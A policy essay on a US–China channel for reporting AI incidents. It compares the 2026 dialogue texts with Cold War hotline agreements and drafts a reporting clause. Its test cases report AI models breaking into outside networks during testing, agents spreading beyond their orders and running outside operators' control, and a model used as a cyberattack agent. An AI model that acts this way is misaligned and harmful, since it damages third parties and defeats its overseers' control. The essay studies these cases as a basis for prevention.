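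The military channels have worked better on other occasions. In October 2020 and January 2021, General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, called his Chinese counterpart, Li Zuocheng, because intelligence reports suggested that Beijing feared an American attack. Li took both calls, and Milley told him that no attack was coming. Beijing may be more willing to talk when it wants information than when it expects a complaint, though two calls are little evidence.

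### Why Washington and Beijing judge the rules differently

The Pentagon complains that Chinese crews ignore rules their government has accepted. In October 2023 it reported more than 180 risky intercepts of American aircraft in two years, more than in the previous decade. In June of that year, a Chinese destroyer crossed the bow of an American destroyer in the Taiwan Strait at a distance of about 140 meters.

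American officials also complain that Beijing suspends the channels. After House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in August 2022, China cancelled talks between military commanders, defense policy talks and the meetings under the maritime agreement. It also suspended several civilian dialogues, including one on climate change. The maritime meetings resumed in April 2024. By contrast, Soviet and American naval officers held their 1980 review on schedule after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan.

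Chinese officials reply that the accidents happen because American ships and planes operate close to China. At a conference in Singapore in June 2023, Li Shangfu, then China's defense minister, said the best way to avoid incidents was for foreign military ships and aircraft to stay away. In this view, rules for safe encounters legitimize the encounters themselves. American officials say their Chinese counterparts have compared such rules to giving a speeding driver a seat belt.

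The underlying legal dispute is over China's claim to a right to restrict foreign military surveillance in its exclusive economic zone, the waters up to 200 nautical miles from its coast. The United States holds that foreign forces have the same freedom there as on the high seas.

The Chinese position has some logic. If the danger of a collision discourages American patrols, making them safer also makes them easier to continue. China also gains less from rules than the Soviet Union did in 1972, because most encounters take place near China's own coast, whereas Soviet ships followed American carriers around the world. But Wang Wei's death in 2001 shows that China bears part of the risk too, and the American flights continued afterward.

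The Pentagon reported that risky intercepts became much rarer after Xi and President Joe Biden met in California in November 2023. The rules had not changed, so the level of danger seems to depend heavily on political decisions in Beijing. This supports the American complaint but also suggests that better rules alone would not achieve much.

In November 2025 Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, said he and his Chinese counterpart had agreed to set up more military channels. In September 2026, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), the two militaries agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". It is unclear whether they have since signed it.

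### China's notice of its 2024 missile test

On 25 September 2024 China fired an ICBM with a dummy warhead into the South Pacific, its first such test over the ocean in more than forty years. It told the United States and several other countries beforehand. The Pentagon welcomed the notice as a step towards reducing the risk of a misunderstanding, and asked for a regular notification arrangement covering missile and space launches. Japan said it had received no notice of the missile test.

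China had no bilateral duty to notify Washington, so it chose whom to tell and what to say. It also notified several countries before its submarine missile test of July 2026, so this may be becoming regular practice. But a missing notice means much less when no agreement requires one, because American officers could not conclude from an unannounced launch that China had broken its word.

China and Russia agreed in 2009 to notify each other of launches and later extended the agreement, so China doesn't object to launch notices in principle. But it trusts Russia more than the United States, and it has generally been wary of transparency towards the United States, whose nuclear forces are much larger than its own.

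### The AI statements of 2024

Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 that their governments should hold talks on AI, and officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The American delegation came from the White House and State Department, and the Foreign Ministry led the Chinese delegation. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, while the Chinese complained about American restrictions on China's access to technology. The two sides issued no joint statement. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) describes the results as modest.

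On 16 November 2024, at a summit in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed the need to keep human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments' accounts of the meeting include this point, so there is little doubt they agreed on it.

The commitment is a political understanding, with no text to sign and no way to verify compliance. It also covers only the final decision. An AI system could still misinterpret satellite data and give a president a false warning of incoming missiles, much as a faulty chip caused false warnings to American officers in 1980. A human would then make the decision based on that false warning.

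Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University in Beijing has suggested extending the commitment to other nuclear powers and adding detailed methods for assessing and controlling the risks. He thinks a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems is unrealistic. His views and those of several other Chinese experts appear in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, a newsletter article by aisafetychina. According to the newsletter, the two governments had not formally discussed AI risks again by May 2026.

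### The dialogue agreed in May 2026

President Trump visited China from 13 to 15 May 2026. The Chinese Foreign Ministry then announced that he and Xi had agreed to establish an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, but gave no details of its scope. Scott Bessent, the Treasury Secretary, called the planned talks on "AI protocols" one of the three most important achievements of the visit. He said they aimed to keep non-state actors from obtaining powerful models and could start within four to eight weeks.

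They started about four months later. In late summer, two sources told Reuters that Bessent would lead AI safety talks in mid-September, while a White House official said no such meeting was planned, according to GDN Online's *US and China gear up for AI safety talks*. China's commerce ministry confirmed on 24 September that the two sides had held their first AI dialogue. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that it took place within the latest round of trade talks. Several websites report that the two countries signed AI pacts in February, May or June, but this is hard to reconcile with the ministry's account of a first dialogue in September.

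Bessent's counterpart was He Lifeng, the Chinese vice premier responsible for the economy. One advantage of leaving AI to economic officials is that Beijing tends to cut military contacts first when relations deteriorate. The trade negotiators also meet often and have the two presidents' attention. But a finance ministry would not normally be the first to learn of a dangerous AI incident, and it has little experience handling security emergencies at night.

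The Chinese experts whose views aisafetychina collected mostly favored a narrow approach. Xiao Qian, also of Tsinghua, warned that one side could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack. She called a sweeping framework unrealistic but listed communication about AI incidents as one subject the two countries could work on. An essay from the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a think tank, warned that losing control of AI could cause nuclear, biological, financial and other problems. It cited Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic, as an example of how quickly AI capabilities were advancing.

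The Chinese objection to rules for military encounters applies less easily to AI, because an incident could begin in either country and warning the other about it would not legitimize anyone's patrols. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University in Shanghai raised a related objection that does apply, writing that China would not accept risk assessments or compliance rules that the United States had defined alone. She also warned against using AI security as an excuse to restrict civilian AI and scientific exchange.

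### The US proposal of September 2026

On 20 September, four days before Trump and Xi were due to meet in Washington, Bessent told reporters in New York that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism". It would cover AI incidents that could affect national security, according to *Bessent*, an Associated Press report (Sedensky, 2026). He argued that the two leading AI powers should move from an "opaque" relationship to a more transparent one. China's state news agency, Xinhua, reported only that the two sides had discussed AI issues.

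The negotiators left American export controls on advanced computer chips out of these talks, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). The controls are probably the most contentious part of the AI rivalry, and tying a channel to them might have delayed it for years. The United States and the Soviet Union likewise made progress on the Hotline and launch notices once they separated these measures from larger arms negotiations.

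Beijing had not said by 21 September whether it accepted the proposal, but both governments announced an agreement later that week. They moved quickly in large part because they agreed to so little. The Hotline agreement took six months in 1963, but its negotiators also settled the technical details.

### The American and Chinese texts compared

The White House published its account of Xi's visit late on Friday 25 September, Washington time, and the Chinese government published its own on the 26th. They neither signed nor published a joint statement. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes the visit's results, and the Chinese Foreign Ministry lists eight "deliverables and understandings", with AI as the seventh. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the AI passages from both.

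| Point | White House | Chinese Foreign Ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Its status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Its purpose | To "exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" | The same, with "AI" for "SI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
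| The channel | The two countries "agreed to establish" one for "SI incidents" | They "agree to establish" one for "AI incidents" |
| Definition of an incident | None | None |

The sentences are so similar that the two sides almost certainly negotiated them together. The agreement on a channel is therefore well documented, even without a joint text.

The most visible difference is the name. The White House also said the two leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The Chinese list uses "AI" throughout and does not mention any agreement on the term. The difference has little practical effect now, because the Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for AI in general. But a binding agreement would need a common definition, since many people use "superintelligence" only for systems far more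 capable than humans. Under that narrower definition, the agreement might not cover an incident involving today's models.

The dates also differ slightly. Both texts allow a meeting during November, although "by November" could strictly mean before the month began. Both refer to the "next" exchange, which fits the commerce ministry's statement that the first had already taken place.

In the terms used for the US–Soviet cases, the agreement on a channel is a political understanding. Unlike the Hotline memorandum, the 2026 accounts are unsigned and contain no specific duties. But they go further than the 1985 Geneva summit statement, which promised only a study, because Trump and Xi have agreed that a channel should exist.

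### What each government expects from the dialogue

Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, supported the dialogue but wrote that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). Guo Jiakun, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson, took nearly the opposite view, describing the United Nations as the main channel for governing AI (Xinhua, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*, 2026). The disagreement need not obstruct a bilateral warning link, which requires no global institution, but it could matter if China asked to include other countries.

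Guo also called the AI dialogue integral to a "constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability". The two governments adopted this phrase in May but describe its basis differently. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on Trump's visit to Beijing bases the relationship on fairness and reciprocity, while the Chinese texts add "respect". Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, calls the result "a mutually useful ambiguity".

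Chinese foreign minister Wang Yi said in September that respect includes respect for the other side's core interests, according to Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026). China counts Taiwan among its core interests. If Beijing sees the AI dialogue as part of the "constructive China-U.S. relationship," it might suspend the dialogue over a dispute about Taiwan, as it suspended the climate talks in 2022.

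Wang described the AI agreement as a commitment to use the dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse of AI. Misuse usually means people using a system to do harm, such as in a cyberattack. The term does not clearly include an accident in which a system escapes its developer's control.

Bessent gave the fullest American account on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on US–China Relations in New York. He said the dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). He expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release and how they keep humans in command. He also repeated that they would set up a direct channel to alert each other to serious incidents. But Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails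 because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

### The reported understanding at Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again for about an hour on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. They met amid new friction over American restrictions on AI chips, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026).

The next day Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, but his wording varied. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as first referring to "any military decisions", then saying that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". Later he said that nobody should launch a "major military operation" without human involvement.

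A rule for any military decision would cover a drone that selects its own target or a ship's gun that automatically fires at an incoming missile, while a rule only for launching major operations would permit both as long as a human had ordered the operation. "Involved" is also vague, since it could mean that a person makes the decision or merely watches a screen.

The Chinese account differs. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that the two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for their relationship. In Xinhua's Russian-language version, Xi says the two countries should increase contacts, prevent AI risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. Xinhua presents this as Xi's own call, and he doesn't mention military decisions.

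The Shenzhen understanding therefore has weaker support than the 2024 nuclear statement, which both governments published in much the same words. Xi may well have agreed with Trump in private, and his public remark is compatible with Bessent's account. But Chinese officials could later deny accepting a rule on military AI without contradicting that remark. More than a week after the meeting, neither government had explained how the understanding would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

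### The November exchange and the missing details

It is unclear whether the AI exchange due in November took place. Bessent said on 10 November that the Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue, and the talks had not yet taken place by 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The presidents then discussed AI at Shenzhen, and either government could count this as the promised exchange. But they also had to cover trade, Taiwan and Iran in the same hour, so they would have had little time to compare how each country tests its models.

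The Chinese commerce ministry announced on 19 November that the new US–China Board of Trade had held its first meeting by video six days earlier. If officials had met about AI, a similar announcement would have been natural, but none seems to have followed. This is only weak evidence that they did not meet, because the first AI dialogue became public as one line in a trade briefing, and officials may have preferred to meet quietly.

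The two governments have publicly defined almost nothing about the channel. The White House text does not specify what would count as an incident, as Stan points out. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) adds that it is unclear what notice each side would give the other. By mid-November the governments had also not said who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes.

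American descriptions of the reportable incidents have changed. In September Bessent mentioned incidents that could affect national security, but the White House text a few days later had no such limit. In November he referred to "serious" incidents, and EconoTimes reports his view that either side should be able to warn the other promptly about incidents involving its own models. That last version might leave out an incident in which criminals in a third country misuse an American or Chinese model without its developer's knowledge. None of these versions requires a government to send a warning or sets a deadline for sending one.

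Wang Zichen, of the Center for China and Globalization in Beijing, sees the September agreements as an effort to make the relationship more durable and less dependent on the two leaders (Associated Press, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, ABC News, 2026). So far, though, nearly every public step on AI has come at or just before a meeting between Trump and Xi, who are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

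## What would a US–China duty to report AI incidents need?

A duty to report AI incidents would need a trigger that officials can recognize quickly, domestic rules that make companies tell their government, and an office that can send a first message before anyone knows who was to blame. Most AI incidents are more like the accidents and false alarms covered by the 1971 agreement than the missile launches covered by the 1988 one, and there is much less evidence that the 1971 duties were used. A duty that began when AI took over AI research would be even harder to design, because outsiders could not see when that happened.

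### Which Cold War triggers worked

| Event that triggers a message | Planned? | How much judgment does the trigger need? | Can the other side see the event? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch of an ICBM or SLBM (1988) | Yes | Almost none | Yes, within minutes |
| Dangerous activity at sea (1972) | Yes | Some | Usually, if its ships or aircraft are nearby |
| Collision at sea (1972) | No | Almost none | Yes, because its own crew is involved |
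| Accident with a possible nuclear detonation (1971) | No | A lot: could it lead to nuclear war? | Sometimes |
| Unidentified objects on a warning system, or interference with it (1971) | No | A lot: could it lead to nuclear war? | Rarely, though it may see forces go on alert |

The launch notices have apparently continued for 38 years, and the two navies complained to each other about incidents at sea even when relations were very poor. Clear cases of a report under the 1971 articles on accidents and warning systems are hard to find, although such messages would be confidential.

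Whether the other side can see an incident seems to matter more than whether anyone planned it. Collisions and false alarms are both unplanned, but neither navy could deny a collision, while Moscow could keep its 1983 false alarm secret.

AI incidents are unplanned too, and officials would often have to judge whether one was serious. Some are more visible than others. If an AI system breaks into a foreign power company, the company may notice the intrusion without knowing whether a government, a criminal or a malfunction caused it. A message would be most useful in such a case, because only the other side can explain what the affected side has seen.

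### When a government gains by reporting

A government that reports an incident gives something away, such as a secret or part of its reputation. It may still gain if silence is more dangerous. As a rough rule, reporting pays when

*p × L > C*

where *p* is the chance that the other government will misread the incident without an explanation, *L* is the loss that would follow, and *C* is the cost of disclosure.

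As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose an American AI system under test breaks into a Chinese power company's network. US officials see a 2 percent chance that Beijing will mistake this for an American attack and retaliate, which would cost the United States $50 billion. The expected loss from silence is therefore $1 billion. If a report would cost $200 million in embarrassment and lost secrets, the United States gains $800 million by sending it. Reporting and silence would cost the same if the chance of a misreading were 0.4 percent. If the intrusion were so well hidden that the chance was only 0.2 percent, the United States would do better to keep quiet.

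The illustration assumes that Beijing believes the report. If the report removed only half the danger because Beijing doubted it, it would be worth $500 million, still more than it costs. But if Beijing distrusted the report enough, it would be worth less than it costs to send.

This explains the Cold War pattern fairly well. For a missile launch, *L* is enormous and *C* is close to zero, so giving notice is worthwhile even if a misreading is unlikely. For the 1983 false alarm, *p* was close to zero once Soviet officers had dismissed it, and *C* was much higher.

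However, the rule counts only the reporting government's own gain. If thieves steal a dangerous American model, a warning might mainly help China protect itself, so the rule could favor silence even when the warning would prevent enormous harm. An agreement can help by making warnings reciprocal, so that each government accepts the drawbacks of disclosure in return for the other's warnings. It can also reduce those drawbacks by keeping messages short and confidential. Once a duty exists, a government caught staying silent will look guiltier than it would have without one.

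### The proposals for a channel

The most detailed design is in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, a paper by Elmgren and Koh published by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. They argue that the existing US–China communication lines are too slow and lack technical staff, shared procedures and protection from political quarrels. The Defense Telephone Link, for example, requires 48 hours' notice to set up a call.

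They define an AI incident as a discrete event in which an AI system's malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behavior endangers life or property and requires "an urgent large-scale response". This leaves out slow problems, such as a model whose performance gradually gets worse. Their provisional recommendations include seven principles:

- The channel should be bilateral, because the two countries lead in AI and a small group is easier to coordinate.
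- It should carry only technical information about incidents, and officials should use it regularly between emergencies.
- Messages should be voluntary and give neither side an advantage.
- It should deal with shared risks, such as malfunctions, loss of control, theft and misuse by criminals or terrorists, and leave hostile acts by either state to other channels.
- Both governments should formally recognize it and provide for its renewal.
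- Civilian agencies should run it, since military contacts are more likely to break down in a political dispute.
- The two governments should be able to expand it later.

The State Department, which already runs the National and Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, could be the American host. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government office with the closest contacts with AI developers, would supply technical knowledge. The Chinese Foreign Ministry could work with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's lead AI regulator. Elmgren and Koh suggest modeling the staffing on that of the American nuclear center, with a director from the State Department and a deputy from CAISI.

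A second IAPS proposal, Godek and Elmgren's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, would put the channel inside a permanent dialogue. The two countries would use the dialogue to agree on definitions, routinely share information, set up notification procedures, and review incidents afterwards. A coordinating group would oversee subgroups of technical officials, company representatives and cybersecurity specialists, including military ones. The proposal is modeled on the 1998 maritime agreement between the two militaries.

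That model has a mixed record, because the maritime meetings survived the 2022 dispute over Taiwan but were unavailable during it. The post-incident reviews are probably the most valuable part of the plan, judging by the US–Soviet naval reviews.

The Chinese proposal closest to these is *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao 2026), by the deputy director of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy. It would begin with emergency contact points in the relevant agencies and build a fuller crisis mechanism later. Its list of subjects for communication includes major safety incidents, unexpected behavior by advanced models, serious AI-enabled cyber events, large failures in critical infrastructure and newly found vulnerabilities. Xiao also wants both governments to avoid new sanctions immediately before a dialogue. That would probably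 improve the talks, but a channel that works only when there are no new sanctions would be unreliable in a crisis.

Experts at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, disagree about how much the US and China should attempt. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) proposes that technical experts exchange their methods for testing models, with no bargaining, binding treaty or even shared norms. It would at most add a commitment to get in touch between meetings when something urgent happens.

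Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, goes further and argues that only humans should be able to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (Baptista and Chen, 2026) reports her proposal and one by Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai, who wants a military hotline for AI incidents. Jiang worries that one country's defensive AI could respond automatically to suspicious activity, and that the other country could mistake the response for an attack and retaliate before anyone understood what had happened.

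Sisson and Jiang both took part in talks that Brookings and the Tsinghua center have held since 2019. Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) concludes that those talks have lasted because of mutual interest rather than mutual trust. The US–Soviet agreements lasted for the same reason. But unofficial experts can keep meeting more easily than governments can, because neither side gives up anything by listening.

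Jiang proposes a military hotline, whereas Elmgren and Koh prefer civilian hosts. A civilian office would be less exposed to political disputes, but it may not know that its country's armed forces caused an incident. Godek and Elmgren would adapt the existing defense channels for military AI, which seems sensible as long as the civilian and military offices in each capital talk to each other.

Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis*, an Institute for Security and Technology article, that Washington and Beijing need to establish a habit of talking before a crisis arrives. The early Hotline carried only yearly greetings, which suggests that building this habit takes regular work as well as test messages.

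### A clause on the 1971 model

Ruhl (2024), in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, proposed an "AI Incidents Measures Agreement" based on the Accidents Measures Agreement. It could also require notice of major training runs and of new AI-enabled military systems. A short clause on incidents alone might read:

1. Each Party shall notify the other immediately, and within 24 hours at most, when its designated office learns of:
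   - an AI system under its jurisdiction that has entered or damaged computer systems in the other country in a way the Party did not order;
   - an AI system under its jurisdiction that is running outside its operator's control and could cause serious harm in the other country; or
   - the theft of an AI system whose capabilities the Parties have agreed to treat as dangerous.
2. The first message shall describe what has happened and give the information that the other Party needs to stop the system or protect itself. It need not identify the cause, the developer or the people responsible.
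3. The notifying Party shall do everything it can to stop the system.
4. Either Party may ask about an unexplained AI incident. The other shall answer within 24 hours, even if only to say that it is still investigating.
5. Each Party shall require AI developers and operators under its jurisdiction to report these events to its designated office without delay.
6. The Parties shall keep all messages confidential. A notification is not an admission of legal responsibility.

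The draft takes the immediate notice and the duty to stop the system from the 1971 agreement. It drops the 1971 condition that an incident must risk nuclear war, because a government reluctant to report could easily use that condition to justify staying silent. The first trigger depends instead on whether a system entered foreign computers and whether the government had ordered it to. The second still requires a judgment about "serious harm", since otherwise governments would have to report every case of a chatbot misbehaving.

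Paragraph 4 is stronger than its 1971 counterpart because it requires an answer. *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026) describes a CNN report of a near miss that shows why an answer could matter. In the spring of 2026, an American special operations analyst used a language model to write an intelligence report, which wrongly indicated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons program. The US military prepared to intercept the ship by force. China could not have reported this incident, because nothing had happened on its side. Washington could have asked China about the ship, but it might not have believed the answer, and asking would have warned the ship if the intelligence report had been true.

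Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, identify seven choices in designing such a system: its purpose, who sends and receives reports, which incidents count, whether harm must already have occurred, how to enforce the duty, whether reporters stay anonymous, and what happens after a report. The draft is weakest on enforcement because it includes no way to enforce the duty. It also leaves out most near misses. Both governments would learn more if these were included, but they would also have to admit to many more embarrassing incidents.

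### Three test cases

**Stolen model weights.** A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who copies them can run the model without its developer's safeguards. Suppose unknown thieves copy the weights of an American model with dangerous hacking abilities. The theft clearly triggers the draft clause once the developer discovers it and tells the government.

Reporting a theft to China is difficult because China may be the thief. Elmgren and Koh limit their channel to theft by third parties and would handle hostile acts by either state elsewhere. But it may take weeks to identify the thieves, and a warning would be most useful during that time. The draft therefore requires notice of any theft, so Washington might sometimes have to notify its main suspect. This would do less harm than it seems to if Washington disclosed only that the weights had been stolen, which the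 thief would already know, though it would still reveal that the developer had noticed.

The duty would also fall unevenly on the two countries. According to MacCarthy and Schonander, almost all Chinese models are open source, so anyone can download their weights without stealing them. American companies keep their best models closed, so the United States would probably make most of the reports. China might have to offer something in return, such as warning the United States when one of its published models turned out to have a dangerous ability.

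**A cyberattack by an AI agent.** An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps with little supervision. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that Chinese attackers had used its Claude model as an agent against about 30 companies and government agencies around the world. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) points out that Anthropic caught the campaign only because it ran on the company's own platform, where staff watch for abuse. If the attackers had run an open model on their own computers, no developer would have been monitoring them.

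The draft would help little if a government had ordered such an attack, because that government would have no duty to report it and would be unlikely to do so voluntarily. The draft would help more if an agent exceeded its orders. For example, if a military agent sent to copy files from one network spread to a hospital, the government that launched it would have to report the unintended spread. It would have a strong reason not to, since reporting would mean admitting to the original operation. But silence would be very risky too, because the victim could see the damage and might well retaliate.

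**Models under test have already reached outside systems.** In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed incidents in which models broke into other organizations' networks during internal testing. According to Xiao, a Chinese open-source model helped contain the agent in one of these incidents.

If the affected network is in the other country, the first trigger applies. If it is in the developer's own country, the draft requires a message only while the system remains out of control and could do serious harm abroad. If a company contained the model within an hour, its government would not have to report the incident, and the other country would learn about it from the newspapers, as Brezhnev apparently did in 1979. The 1971 agreement had the same gap. The post-incident reviews that Godek and Elmgren propose could fill it.

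### Can governments report what companies know?

In 1971 the US and Soviet governments owned the weapons and the warning systems, so they knew about an accident almost as soon as their officers did. AI companies now hold most of the information about AI incidents. Al-Sayed argues in *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks* (2026) that a channel modelled on the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers is pointless unless states also regulate the companies. She notes that some recent hacking incidents became known only because companies reported them voluntarily.

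The draft clause requires a government to report only what its office learns, so without paragraph 5, a government could avoid reporting incidents by not learning about them. US federal rules are still mostly voluntary. An executive order of June 2026 encourages developers to give the government up to 30 days of access to certain models before releasing them, but developers can refuse.

Participants in a workshop that Concordia AI helped organize in Singapore warned that punishing companies too severely for the incidents they report may discourage them from being open. Al-Sayed worries, by contrast, that a channel between states could hide failures for which developers should answer. Domestic law could address both concerns by punishing companies for concealing an incident and judging their responsibility for the incident itself separately. Paragraph 6 protects the message between governments,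 but it would not prevent a court from examining what a company had done.

Elmgren and Koh accept that both countries' domestic reporting systems are underdeveloped but argue for starting the channel anyway, because fixing them first may take too long. This is reasonable for the channel's equipment and staff, which take time to prepare. A binding duty to report is different, because if American companies had to inform their government and Chinese companies did not, or the reverse, each side would soon suspect the other of hiding incidents. According to the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), Chinese state television already raised this point in a post before the September talks, demanding that the United States first prove that any rules apply equally to American companies.

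### Slow attribution and secrecy

Investigators may need weeks to establish who caused a cyber incident. Elmgren and Koh avoid this problem by keeping attribution out of the channel, and the draft does the same. Jiang's proposed hotline would likewise let a government say only that an AI operation was accidental, unauthorized or still under investigation.

But an attacker would say that too, and a denial is easy to send, so it should not reassure anyone much. Information that helps the victim stop the system is more convincing, because a real attacker would ruin its own operation by providing it. This is the reason for paragraph 2. Technical help is still a weaker check than the one a launch notice allows, because an attacker might sacrifice one tool to protect another.

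To block an AI system, the victim may need to know how it got in, but sharing that could expose a weakness in software that both countries use, or a method that American spies wanted to keep. In such cases, governments would probably send less than the draft requires. The two sides could reduce the problem by agreeing in advance on a short form that covers the affected addresses and the time of the intrusion but not the model's design.

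A more basic objection is that China would sign and then cheat. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) argues that Beijing wants AI arms control because American companies would obey the rules while the Chinese Communist Party made sure that Chinese companies did not. This may be a good argument against mutual limits on AI development, but it is weaker against a reporting duty, because American reports could still be worth sending if China sent none. In the illustration above, Washington gains $800 million from its message whatever Beijing does next time. The objection is strongest for reports of stolen weights, because the sender's main benefit is the hope of similar warnings in return.

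In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, Lonergan (2026) draws the same distinction. She classes the planned channel as a confidence-building measure, which she defines as a voluntary, non-binding step that makes rivals less opaque to each other. Her reasons are that the channel would not restrain either country's AI development or change the balance between them, and that it has no enforcement or verification.

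The US–Soviet agreements had a similar purpose but were legally binding, so a US–China reporting duty need not be voluntary. As a compromise, the two governments could make binding only those duties whose neglect the other side would notice. Each could promise to staff its office at all hours, acknowledge every message within an hour and answer questions within a day. The duty to report incidents without being asked could start as a political understanding and become binding once both countries had domestic reporting rules. This agreement would be less impressive, but both sides could tell whether it was working.

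### Who would send the message?

In Washington, no single agency has both technical knowledge of AI models and the authority to act on it. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* calls this the expertise-authority gap, a term Xiao also uses. CAISI tests models but does not control their release, and its position is insecure. In April 2026 the White House forced out its new head after four days because he had worked for Anthropic. The National Security Agency has more influence, but it is an awkward partner for Beijing because it is an intelligence service that conducts cyber operations. The Treasury leads the talks with a small staff and little background in AI.

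China has similar divisions among its internet regulator, industry and science ministries, security services and army. Baptista and Chen report that China's Foreign Ministry handles AI through its arms control department, while Washington has no single equivalent office. But replies may still be slow. They quote Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, who writes that nobody in the Chinese system wants to communicate with the Americans until the top leaders have decided on a response, which may take days or longer.

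Freeman's point is probably the most serious practical objection to any AI hotline, and it applies to the draft's 24-hour limit too. Elmgren and Koh hope the Cyberspace Administration could pass messages to technical staff without first sending them up the political chain, but they offer no example of a Chinese agency doing this with Washington in a crisis. The leaders would have to approve a set of standard messages beforehand, so that a duty officer could send one without asking permission. The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers use fixed formats in this way. Al-Sayed thinks writing such forms would also help by forcing each government to work out who in its own system needs to know what.

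The right people also have to meet before they can agree on a form. MacCarthy and Schonander say that the 2024 Geneva talks turned to politics because the United States sent technical experts and China sent diplomats. The Asia Society analysis describes the American team as generalists who could not evaluate advanced models. The two accounts may use different standards, since a White House technology official knows more about AI than most diplomats but does not test models for a living. Either way, few of the people who would have to recognize an incident were there.

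### Could duties begin when AI automates AI research?

Some people want governments to accept stronger duties once AI systems do most AI research. They worry about recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI builds a better one, possibly faster than people can check the results. In 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support international efforts to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The Center for American Progress reports that OpenAI and Anthropic later endorsed the letter, but that the letter did not define how pacing would work.

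The Center for American Progress proposes that Washington and Beijing define a "genuine security threat" from advanced AI that would require them to slow development. The phrase comes from the same Chinese television post, which used it to distinguish such threats from mere technological competition. This is the closest any of the 2026 proposals comes to a trigger for new duties, but it does not set a level of research automation, and what counts as a threat is a matter of judgment. On 8 September, Bessent rejected a pause, arguing that China would not pause either.

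The Asia Society analysis mentions recursive self-improvement as a subject for later talks in "the most optimistic scenario". The Institute for Security and Technology has a separate initiative on how to oversee models capable of it. To write a level of recursive self-improvement into an agreement, the two governments would need a common way to measure it, and the obvious measures all have problems.

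The change is gradual, to begin with. One leading company has said that AI is already helping to develop its successors, according to the Center for American Progress, so a trigger worded as the "start" of automation may already have passed. A share of the work sounds more precise. Suppose AI does a share *s* of the research almost instantly and people do the rest at their old speed. A project then takes only 1 − *s* of its former time, so research goes 1/(1 − *s*) times as fast:

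| Share of research work that AI does | Speed compared with people alone |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times |
| 80% | 5 times |
| 90% | 10 times |
| 95% | 20 times |
| 99% | 100 times |

Real companies would speed up less than this, because experiments need computing time however quickly an AI system designs them. But a threshold would still be hard to set, because most of the acceleration comes near the end, where a measurement error of five percentage points can hide a doubling of speed. A government that chose 95 percent to avoid a premature trigger might have very little time left to act.

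The share is also hard to define. If it means lines of code, a company could reach 95 percent while people still chose every experiment. If it means hours of human work saved, someone has to estimate how long the work would have taken people. Measuring the pace of progress would avoid both problems, but a company's progress can also speed up because it bought more chips or had a good idea.

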